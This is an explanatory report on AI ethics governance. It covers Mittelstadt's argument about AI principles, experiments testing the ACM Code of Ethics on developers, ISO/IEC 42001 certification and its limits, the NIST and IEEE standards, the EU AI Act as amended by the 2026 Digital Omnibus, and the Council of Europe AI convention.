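A more practical version would leave most developers unlicensed but require a named, licensed person to approve each high-risk system, much as a licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge. That person would have a strong reason to refuse a dangerous release. But the scheme would fail if companies could choose the most lenient approver or withhold the information needed for a proper check.

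### Mittelstadt's four premises

Mittelstadt's case for licensing is part of a broader argument about AI principles, which closely resemble those of medical ethics. The medical principles have strongly influenced how doctors behave, but medicine supports them in four ways that AI development does not, so Mittelstadt doubts that AI principles will work as well.

Mittelstadt's first premise is that AI development lacks the common aims found in medicine. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the patient's best interests. AI developers mostly work for companies, whose main duties are to their shareholders, and the people affected by an AI system may not be its customers. A bank that buys a loan-scoring system wants to avoid bad loans, while an applicant wants the money. Hospitals and drug companies also have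 to make money, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests, and that a law giving AI developers similar duties would count as a success for AI ethics. No such law has followed. The EU AI Act sets requirements for companies and their products but does not oblige developers to put users' interests first, so the premise still holds.

The second premise is that AI development lacks a professional history that produced clear norms. Medicine's norms often became more specific after a scandal. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the American research rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Computing has had professional codes since 1966, but Mittelstadt considers the ACM and IEEE codes short, theoretical and lacking in practical advice.

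More recent evidence suggests that developers still do not share a body of norms. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people from 43 countries, most of them in AI development teams. Product managers, requirements analysts and researchers generally knew more about AI ethics principles than software testers and security specialists did. Europeans reported knowing less than North Americans about most principles and government initiatives. The exceptions were data protection, privacy and the AI Act, all matters of EU law, so developers may learn a rule more readily when it is legally binding. The survey is a rough guide because participants volunteered online and rated their own knowledge.

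The third thing Mittelstadt found missing was methods for putting principles into practice. To apply a principle such as fairness, a developer has to turn it into a norm (for example, the system should make mistakes equally often for men and women) and then into a requirement (the two error rates may differ by at most two percentage points in a test on 5,000 cases). By 2019 researchers had devised methods for bringing values into design, but had tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

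This premise has weakened the most. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) set out a process for a company's internal auditors to check a system against the company's declared principles before release. International standards bodies have since published detailed guidance on managing AI. There is still little proof that such methods work in ordinary companies. Baldwin and colleagues cite interviews in which developers complained of too few practical tools and too little support from their organisations. Some relied on informal advice from colleagues.

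Mittelstadt's final premise is that AI lacks legal and professional accountability. Negligent doctors risk losing their licence and being sued by patients. In 2019 AI developers faced little comparable outside areas such as data protection. The legal half of the premise is now out of date in the EU and some American states, which have passed AI laws, but those laws mainly impose duties on companies. An individual developer who ignores the ACM Code risks no more from ACM than in 2019.

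AI development now has more methods and more law than when Mittelstadt wrote, but developers still owe no duty of loyalty to the people their work affects, and they belong to no profession with real power over its members. Even if all four of Mittelstadt's premises were true, they would show only that principles cannot guarantee ethical AI. Codes might still improve some decisions, and researchers can test whether they do.

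### Experiments on developers

Research on workplaces in general gives some reason to doubt that codes change behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites a 2001 study of business codes, based on 57 interviews, in which fewer than half of the codes influenced behaviour.

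McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM Code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM Code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The control group read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

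Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each a short description of an ethical problem, and chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers took most of the problems from an online forum for programmers and an earlier study of business students. The vignettes covered topics such as collecting users' data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with customers. One was about whether to copy an employer's data to a personal drive to work at home.

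There was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any vignette, for students or for professionals. Some vignettes left little room for improvement. For example, nearly all the students refused to copy the data home, whether or not they had seen the Code. There was plenty of room in others, including one that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's software reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. In that vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who had received the Code chose to write software that would evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 in the control group.

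Unexpectedly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had agreed to write the software in that vignette, compared with 12 of the other 44. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = .013), and McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking developers' decisions to well-known scandals might influence them more than a code does. But the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Those who mentioned it may already have followed the news more closely or cared more about ethics. They may also have recognised that writing such software had cost Volkswagen billions of dollars.

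*Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial with a larger sample of 225 IT students and professionals. The experimental group received a livelier, multimedia version of the ACM Code, and both groups answered questions about ethical dilemmas and their own morality. The researchers again found no significant difference between the groups.

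Together, the two studies are good evidence that seeing the ACM Code once does not transform developers' decisions, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect. In McNamara and colleagues' vignette on the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals with the Code chose the more popular action, compared with 59% of the control group. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to +31 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter across a whole industry. The control group's instructions may also have hidden an effect, because they mentioned strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared the Code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics.

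Answers to a questionnaire also differ from decisions at work. The participants had no deadline, no manager pressing them to finish and no job to lose. Those pressures might make a code even less effective. But an employer can also discuss its code regularly and discipline people who ignore it, and neither experiment included those measures.

The experiments also did not test active training, in which developers might practise on realistic cases and defend their decisions to colleagues. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues therefore recommend studying more active forms of exposure. Existing research on teaching is of limited help. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), on the job searches of computer science students, points out that most studies measure students' self-reported interest in ethics, and only a few observe whether students apply what they learned. McNamara and colleagues list several studies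 in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

### Support for developers who refuse

Defenders of codes can reply that these experiments test the wrong thing. Many developers already know that they should not write software to cheat a safety test, but they lack a way to refuse without seeming difficult or disloyal. A code lets them present the refusal as the standard of their profession, and it gives colleagues who accept the same code a reason to support them. In Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, ACM's president quotes a young programmer who now knew what to tell the boss because of the new Code.

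The *Code of Ethics* that the IEEE Computer Society and ACM wrote for software engineers in 1999 describes itself as a foundation to which individuals and teams can appeal. Under the code, managers must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with it or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Engineers must report significant violations to the authorities when talking to the people involved would clearly be useless or dangerous. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities.

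Refusal can work when enough employees join in. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reports that Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting of the ACM Code, was encouraged by the protests at Google that April. Thousands of employees urged the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that might have used its AI to direct drone strikes more accurately, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But the protests began before ACM adopted the new Code, so they are not evidence that the Code changes behaviour.

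The reply is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A good test would compare similar companies with and without a code, measuring how often developers refuse or report dangerous work and what then happens to them. It would also have to count the people who stay silent. Baldwin and colleagues cite a survey of software developers in which 25% of participants from marginalised groups did not feel able to intervene when an ethical problem arose.

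A code also offers little protection if the employer has not adopted it. A manager who belongs to IEEE breaks its code by punishing a whistleblower, but the code does not bind the company, which can still dismiss the whistleblower unless the law forbids it. An employer that wanted its engineers to speak up could write the ban on punishing people who raise ethical concerns into their employment contracts, so that the engineers could enforce it in court.

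## What do the ISO, IEEE and NIST standards require, and what does a certificate prove?

Unlike professional codes, technical standards apply to the employer, and they are usually more detailed. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, can have an outside auditor certify that it does and show the certificate to its customers. IEEE and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, have written other well-known texts for AI developers.

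### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, and companies take part through the body in their own country. ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which dates from 2017. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 countries as participating members, which have to vote on the committee's drafts, and another 16 as observers.

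A standard begins as a proposal, usually from one country. If enough participating members support it and promise to send experts, a working group writes a draft. The committee's members comment, and the group revises the text until it has broad agreement. National bodies then vote on the draft. Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A last vote on the finished text follows the same rule. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 lists the dates of that vote as 6 October to 1 December 2023, and the standard was published on 18 December.

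The experts mostly work for companies, universities, consultancies and government agencies. ISO does not pay them, so their employers cover their time and travel. A large technology company can easily keep several people on a project for years, while a small firm or charity may struggle to spare one. National bodies pay membership fees to ISO, and both earn money by selling the finished standards.

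Groups that represent other interests can join as liaison organisations, which can read drafts, comment and send experts but cannot vote. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and UNESCO among the AI committee's liaisons.

### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation plans, runs and reviews its AI work. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that follows one of those can extend its existing procedures. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

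Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious insurance claims, and insurers investigate the flagged claims before paying. To follow ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), as the standard's full title begins, the company would work through these steps:

1. **Scope.** The company decides which of its activities the management system covers and writes this down. It identifies the laws that apply and the people with an interest in its AI, including claimants as well as the insurers that buy the software. It then decides which of their requirements it will address.
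2. **Leadership.** Top managers adopt an AI policy, provide the necessary resources and put someone in charge of conformity. The policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.
3. **Risk assessment.** The company sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies its risks, considers their consequences for the company, for individuals and for society, and estimates how likely they are. It then compares the results with its criteria.
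4. **Impact assessment.** The company examines what the software could do to people and society, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. An honest claimant might wait weeks for money, for example, or an insurer might treat every flag as proof of fraud.
5. **Controls.** The company chooses measures to deal with the risks, which the standard calls controls, and checks them against a list in Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary.
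6. **Internal audit.** At planned intervals, people who did not do the work themselves check whether the company follows its own procedures and the standard. Top managers review the results.
7. **Correction.** When the company finds a failure, it fixes it and removes the cause. If nobody tested the latest release, running the missing test is not enough. The company also has to find out why its procedures let an untested version through.

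Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups. They include a way for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, criteria for testing a system, logs of what it does in use, and a plan for telling users about incidents. Annex B adds guidance on each control. A company has to consider this guidance but can choose another method.

The company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or leaving out each one. It might leave out a control because it judged the control unnecessary in its risk assessment and no law or contract requires it. Managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. A customer would learn more about what a certified company does from this statement than from the certificate.

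The standard has strict requirements for procedure but is flexible about results. A company must carry out a risk assessment, but it writes the criteria itself. The standard sets no limits on error rates or on differences between groups. This flexibility allows the same text to apply to a hospital, a bank and a developer of large language models.

### The companion standards

Four other documents from the same committee support ISO/IEC 42001:

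- **ISO/IEC 22989** defines AI terms, so that companies and auditors use the same vocabulary.
- **ISO/IEC 23894** gives guidance on managing AI risks.
- **ISO/IEC 42005** gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment.
- **ISO/IEC 42006** sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

CEN, one of Europe's standards organisations, approved ISO/IEC's text unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026. National bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies did not have to follow it. European standards bodies have written a separate text, EN 18286, for the quality-management duties in the AI Act.

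### The NIST framework

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023, as Congress had directed. The framework is voluntary and free, and it lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. Systems should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases managed.

The practical part of the framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation, while the other three apply to particular systems. The company with the insurance software would "map" its uses and the people it could affect, "measure" how often it wrongly flags honest claims, and "manage" the problems it finds, switching the software off if necessary.

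NIST divides the functions into 72 more specific outcomes. One of them is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. The main practical difference is that NIST's framework is guidance and has no certification scheme. A company can say it follows the framework after adopting only a few of the outcomes, and no auditor checks the claim. Some American states nevertheless give legal advantages to companies that use the framework.

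NIST has added more specific guidance since 2023. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says the agency released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. The main document is also changing. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

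On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the heading under which NIST now lists its AI work. The draft keeps the names of the four functions. Until NIST completes it, companies that want a finished text still have to use the 2023 version.

### The IEEE 7000 series

The IEEE 7000 series deals with ethical problems in the design of AI and other autonomous systems. Working groups of volunteer experts write the standards, without the national delegations that ISO and IEC use. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how engineers can ask the people who will be affected by a system what they value, and turn the answers into design requirements. Others in the series cover privacy, algorithmic bias and how systems behave when they fail.

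IEEE 7001 shows how a standard can make a principle as broad as transparency testable. It grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. To reach level 3 for users, a system has to give a brief, immediate explanation of its latest action whenever a user asks. A tester can check this by using the system and asking it to explain what it just did.

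This is much more precise than the OECD's call for transparency. Still, while a tester can easily confirm that the software produced an explanation, finding out whether the explanation is true may require access to the model and a good deal of research. IEEE 7001 also does not prescribe one level for all products, so a developer or its customer has to decide which level the product needs.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | IEEE 7001 |
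|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts from national bodies | A US government agency | Volunteer experts |
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | How an organisation handles AI risks | How transparent a system is |
| Form | Requirements | Suggested outcomes | Requirements at several levels |
| How an outsider can check | Audit of the organisation | No official scheme | Test of the system |
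| Price | Paid | Free | Free |

### From accreditation to a certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies, most of them private companies, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check that certification bodies are competent by inspecting their offices and files and sometimes watching their auditors at work.

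Accreditation bodies have long judged certifiers against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for audits of AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Some certifiers were already issuing certificates before then, without an international standard for what an auditor of AI management needed to know.

An audit has two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents, including its scope, risk assessment and statement of applicability, to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. The company has to correct any serious failure before it can receive a certificate, but for a minor one it only needs a credible plan to correct it.

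The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company needs a full reassessment before the certificate expires. If the company stops following the standard, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has gone through the first part of this cycle. It announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition service. A buyer therefore needs to check that a supplier's certificate covers the product on offer.

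Buyers should also check that the certifier is accredited, because anyone can issue a certificate. Even an accredited certifier has a conflict of interest, since the company it audits chooses it and pays its fee, and a lenient certifier may attract more customers. The accreditation body limits this risk because it can withdraw the certifier's accreditation, but it observes only a small share of the audits.

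### How a certified company can release a biased system

Suppose the company with the insurance software decides that the software's false alarm rate may differ between groups of claimants by up to ten percentage points. In tests before release, the software wrongly flags 4% of honest claims from native English speakers and 12% of those from people who learned English later, probably because the model associates unusual phrasing with fraud. The eight-point gap meets the company's criterion. A manager accepts the remaining risk, and the company releases the software.

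The auditors find a written criterion, a documented test, an impact assessment that mentions claimants and a signature from the right manager. They could object if the company had ignored claimants or had no reasoning behind its criterion, but they cannot replace the company's ten-point criterion with a figure they prefer, and they do not test the software themselves. The company gets its certificate even though the software wrongly flags 1,200 of every 10,000 honest claims from people who learned English later, compared with 400 of every 10,000 from native speakers.

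A less careful company could reach the same result by accident. Its test data might include too few people from one group to reveal the problem, or the auditors might sample the records of a different product. The bias could also appear after the audit, when an update changes how the model behaves.

If a journalist later exposes the bias, the company will not necessarily lose its certificate. It has to respond to the failure, correct it and look for the cause, and it still conforms if it does. A court could separately find that the software discriminates unlawfully, and the certificate would not in itself be a defence.

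The certificate is still reasonable evidence that the company has assigned responsibility for its AI, looks for risks and keeps records. In this example, the records would show investigators that the managers knew about the eight-point gap and accepted it. An uncertified company might have released the same software without measuring the gap.

Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* page accurately describes the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Certified companies often make larger claims. G-P (2026), a company that helps others hire staff abroad, announced its certificate as "Setting the Global Standard for Trust and Ethical AI in Global Employment". Von Maltitz (2026), the head of 1Stream, a South African supplier of AI voice agents, argues in *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI* that customers need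 independent verification to trust the AI that speaks to them, and offers the certificate as that verification.

*Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, goes further and promises that clients can "entirely bypass" their usual months-long reviews of a new supplier. An insurer that relied on this promise when buying the fraud software would skip testing it on its own customers' claims, which is the check most likely to reveal the problem.

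Certifying the product itself would answer the buyer's question more directly. Certification bodies already do this for many goods under ISO/IEC 17065, and ISO notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of such schemes for AI. But someone would first have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The certificate would also go out of date whenever the developer substantially changed the model, which for some products happens every few weeks.

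### How many developers have certificates, and do they help?

Nobody publishes a reliable worldwide count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Aventra Group put the number at fewer than 400 in October 2026, but gave no source and had an interest in making its certificate seem rare. ISO surveys certificates annually, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the results. The summary lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Even if the true number for ISO/IEC 42001 were ten times Aventra's figure, there would be only about 4% as many certificates for AI management as for information security.

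The survey may be inconclusive even when it includes the AI standard, because certifiers do not have to take part. Mesopartner, a consultancy, notes that some important ones in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries did not take part in 2019.

Companies that only use AI can also apply for certification, so there are fewer certified developers than certified organisations. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* names Anthropic, which received its certificate in January 2025, and the automation company UiPath, but also Changi Airport in Singapore. Many of the other certified organisations are small. Dynascale, a workforce-software company on the Isle of Man, passed a combined audit for AI management and information security with no failures, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026).

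No published study appears to have tested whether certified developers release safer or fairer systems than others. A simple comparison would not show whether certification made the difference, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply. Counting incidents could even make certification look harmful, since a certified company has to record failures that another might never notice. In a better study, outsiders would test the same kind of product from many companies before and after some of the companies became certified, then compare the changes. Researchers have studied older management standards, including ISO 14001 on the environment, for much longer.

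The prospect of losing a large customer probably makes certified companies update their records before each yearly audit. It gives them much less reason to go beyond their own risk criteria, because auditors will not penalise them for meeting only those criteria.

### Objections to technical standards

Critics object that people have to pay to read many of the rules. IEC (2023) sells ISO/IEC 42001 as a 51-page document under copyright terms that forbid reposting. Free previews include the opening clauses but not the Annex A controls, so claimants, journalists and small charities have to buy the text to find out what a certified company promised.

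Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work, which would otherwise depend more on governments or large sponsors. The price is also small compared with the cost of an audit. This is a fair answer for companies that want a certificate, but it does not help the people their products affect. NIST and IEEE show that free publication is possible, although taxpayers fund NIST, and IEEE has income from members and from its other standards. ISO and IEC could at least publish the controls, so that outsiders could understand a company's statement of applicability.

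Critics also complain that large companies dominate the drafting. They can afford to send experts to every meeting, and they benefit from requirements that match what they already do. A start-up may need to hire a consultant to produce documents that a large company's compliance department already has. Consumer groups and trade unions have less money for the work and no vote in the committee.

Defenders point out that companies know how AI is built, and that a committee without them would make mistakes. They add that countries vote, not companies, and that a determined minority of countries can block a draft. National bodies are supposed to consult a range of interests before they vote, and the EU helps pay for consumer, union and small-business groups to take part in standards work. These safeguards make it hard for one company to push through a text that most countries oppose. They have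 less effect on the early drafts, when the people present choose the structure and wording. Anyone who comments later usually has to argue for a change.

The most serious objection is that standards can present choices about values as technical ones. It is a political and moral question how many honest claimants an insurer may wrongly suspect, and whether those errors may fall more heavily on one group. Engineers have no special authority to answer such questions, and voters cannot remove a standards committee.

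ISO/IEC 42001 mostly avoids this problem by leaving such questions to each company and to the law. This is defensible, since a committee with members from dozens of countries could hardly set one limit on unfairness for all of them. But the choice then passes to the company's managers, who have a financial interest in the answer, and the certificate does not show what they chose. A simple improvement would be for certified companies to publish their main risk criteria, so that customers and regulators could argue about the ten-point limit itself.

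The choice of subjects in a standard can be political. ISO/IEC 42001 requires every company that adopts it to decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI management, while the White House ordered NIST to remove climate change from its framework. An engineer could follow either document correctly without learning that governments disagree about what it should cover.

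## What do binding laws and treaties require?

The EU AI Act was the first comprehensive law on AI. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results that people use there. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed the largest group of these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

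ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how much risk to accept. A legislature can make that decision for everyone, as the AI Act does by banning a few uses. For most other risky uses, the Act requires companies to look for problems and deal with them, but it doesn't set exact limits.

### Risk levels and banned uses

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mainly by what people use them for. It bans uses with unacceptable risk and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds almost no requirements for the rest, such as spam filters. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

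The European Commission lists nine prohibited practices:

1. Manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
2. Exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
3. Social scoring
4. Predicting that an individual will commit a crime, based only on their profile or personality
5. Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build facial-recognition databases
6. Inferring emotions at work or in education
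7. Using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion
8. Identifying people in public places in real time for the police
9. Generating sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, the police may use live facial recognition to search for a kidnapping victim if a court or an independent authority approves.

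The EU added the ninth ban in 2026 in response to "nudification" apps. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems that their providers intend for making such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse these requests. The developer of a general image generator therefore needs reasonable safeguards even if it never intended this use. The ban does not stop developers from building the technical capability to make such images.

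### Which systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing whether someone qualifies for a loan. In regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, AI is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment.

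The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. In a lift, for example, the definition covers software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that only predicts where passengers will be waiting.

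Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU plans to write equivalent requirements into the laws that already govern them.

Because the Act relies on a list of high-risk uses, a harmful system can be left off. The insurance software that wrongly flagged three times as many honest claims from people who learned English later would probably not count as high-risk. The list covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that looks for suspicious claims. The claimants would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

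A provider can also judge for itself that its system is not high-risk, even though the system's use is on the list. This exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Digital Omnibus reduced the information that providers must register under this exception, but national authorities can still ask for the provider's assessment.

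### The duties on high-risk systems

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 requires their providers to have a quality-management system. Suppose a company sells banks software that scores loan applicants:

| Article | What it requires | What the loan-software company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Test whether the software treats some groups unfairly |
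| 10. Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Add records from young applicants if the data contains too few |
| 11. Technical documentation | Document the system before selling it | Describe the design, data and test results |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Record which version scored each applicant |
| 13. Information for deployers | Supply clear instructions | Tell banks where the scores are less reliable |
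| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Give loan officers a way to reject a score |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each | Measure errors and protect the software from tampering |
| 17. Quality management | Keep written procedures and assign responsibilities | Name the manager who approves updates |

Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, except that a regulator can overrule the company's managers. If they accept a gap of ten percentage points between groups, the regulator can order them to fix the software. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no numerical limit for such a gap. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, also makes compliance depend on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Standards will have to provide much of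 the missing detail.

A company cannot easily check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows its use for bias testing in exceptional cases. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must not share the sensitive data with anyone else and must delete it once the bias is corrected. The earlier permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the new one also covers deployers and other kinds of AI, so a bank using the software could run its own check.

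The bank has duties too. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must assess how the software could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Public bodies must make the same assessment for most high-risk systems, but many private deployers don't have to.

### Conformity assessment

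Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and, for most listed uses, registers the system in the EU database.

Providers do their own assessments for most systems on the list of high-risk uses, including loan scoring. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment, which may involve a notified body.

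A company can therefore put a CE mark on loan software that no outsider has examined, but it needs an outside audit to get an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The CE mark is still the more serious commitment, because the company takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance and must monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Authorities can demand its documents, and a false declaration can lead to a fine.

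### Fines and regulators

The Act has three tiers of fines. In each, the maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Maximum for a company with a €1 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million | 7% | €70 million |
| Breaking most other duties, including those on high-risk systems | €15 million | 3% | €30 million |
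| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €10 million |

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000 for selling a banned system. Under the amended Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, member states also have to consider whether a smaller company could survive the penalty.

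National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's tutoring app built on an OpenAI model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the AI Office can supervise, the office has four months to say whether it will.

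That division should stop 27 countries from investigating the same chatbot separately, but it makes enforcement depend on one office. The preamble on EUR-Lex calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff, but it does not set a number.

### The amended timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July.

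| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on AI literacy | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Same |
| December 2026 | The ban on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | New |
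| 2 December 2027 | Duties on listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council said they changed the Act mainly because the standards meant to explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies. Companies had a reasonable complaint, because a small firm would have struggled to prove that its software was accurate enough before anyone had agreed how to measure accuracy. But the delay also benefits companies that did not prepare, and a loan applicant has to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

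Some duties apply despite the delay. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members that the transparency duties already applied to many of them. Other EU law also still applies, including the ban on discrimination and the data protection rules on automated decisions.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI covers some of the same ground as the AI Act, but it addresses states instead of companies. Each state that joins must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights. The convention also requires measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, along with ways for people to complain about violations of their rights (Council of Europe, 2024).

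These obligations apply fully to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. If a tax office hires a contractor to run an AI system that selects people for investigation, the state is still bound by these obligations.

For other private companies, the state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the principles to companies and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act.

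The second option could require very little. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the treaty's explanatory report, which allows states to use voluntary measures. A government, though itself bound by the treaty, could therefore respond to the risks of private loan software by supporting an industry code that places no binding obligation on banks.

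Early drafts covered private companies directly and gave people specific rights, including a right to have a human review certain decisions. The negotiators removed both in a draft published in July 2023. Civil society groups blamed the United States and other countries outside the Council for weakening the text, but the negotiating positions are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

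The final treaty also leaves out several important areas:

- It does not cover national defence.
- States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still applies.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

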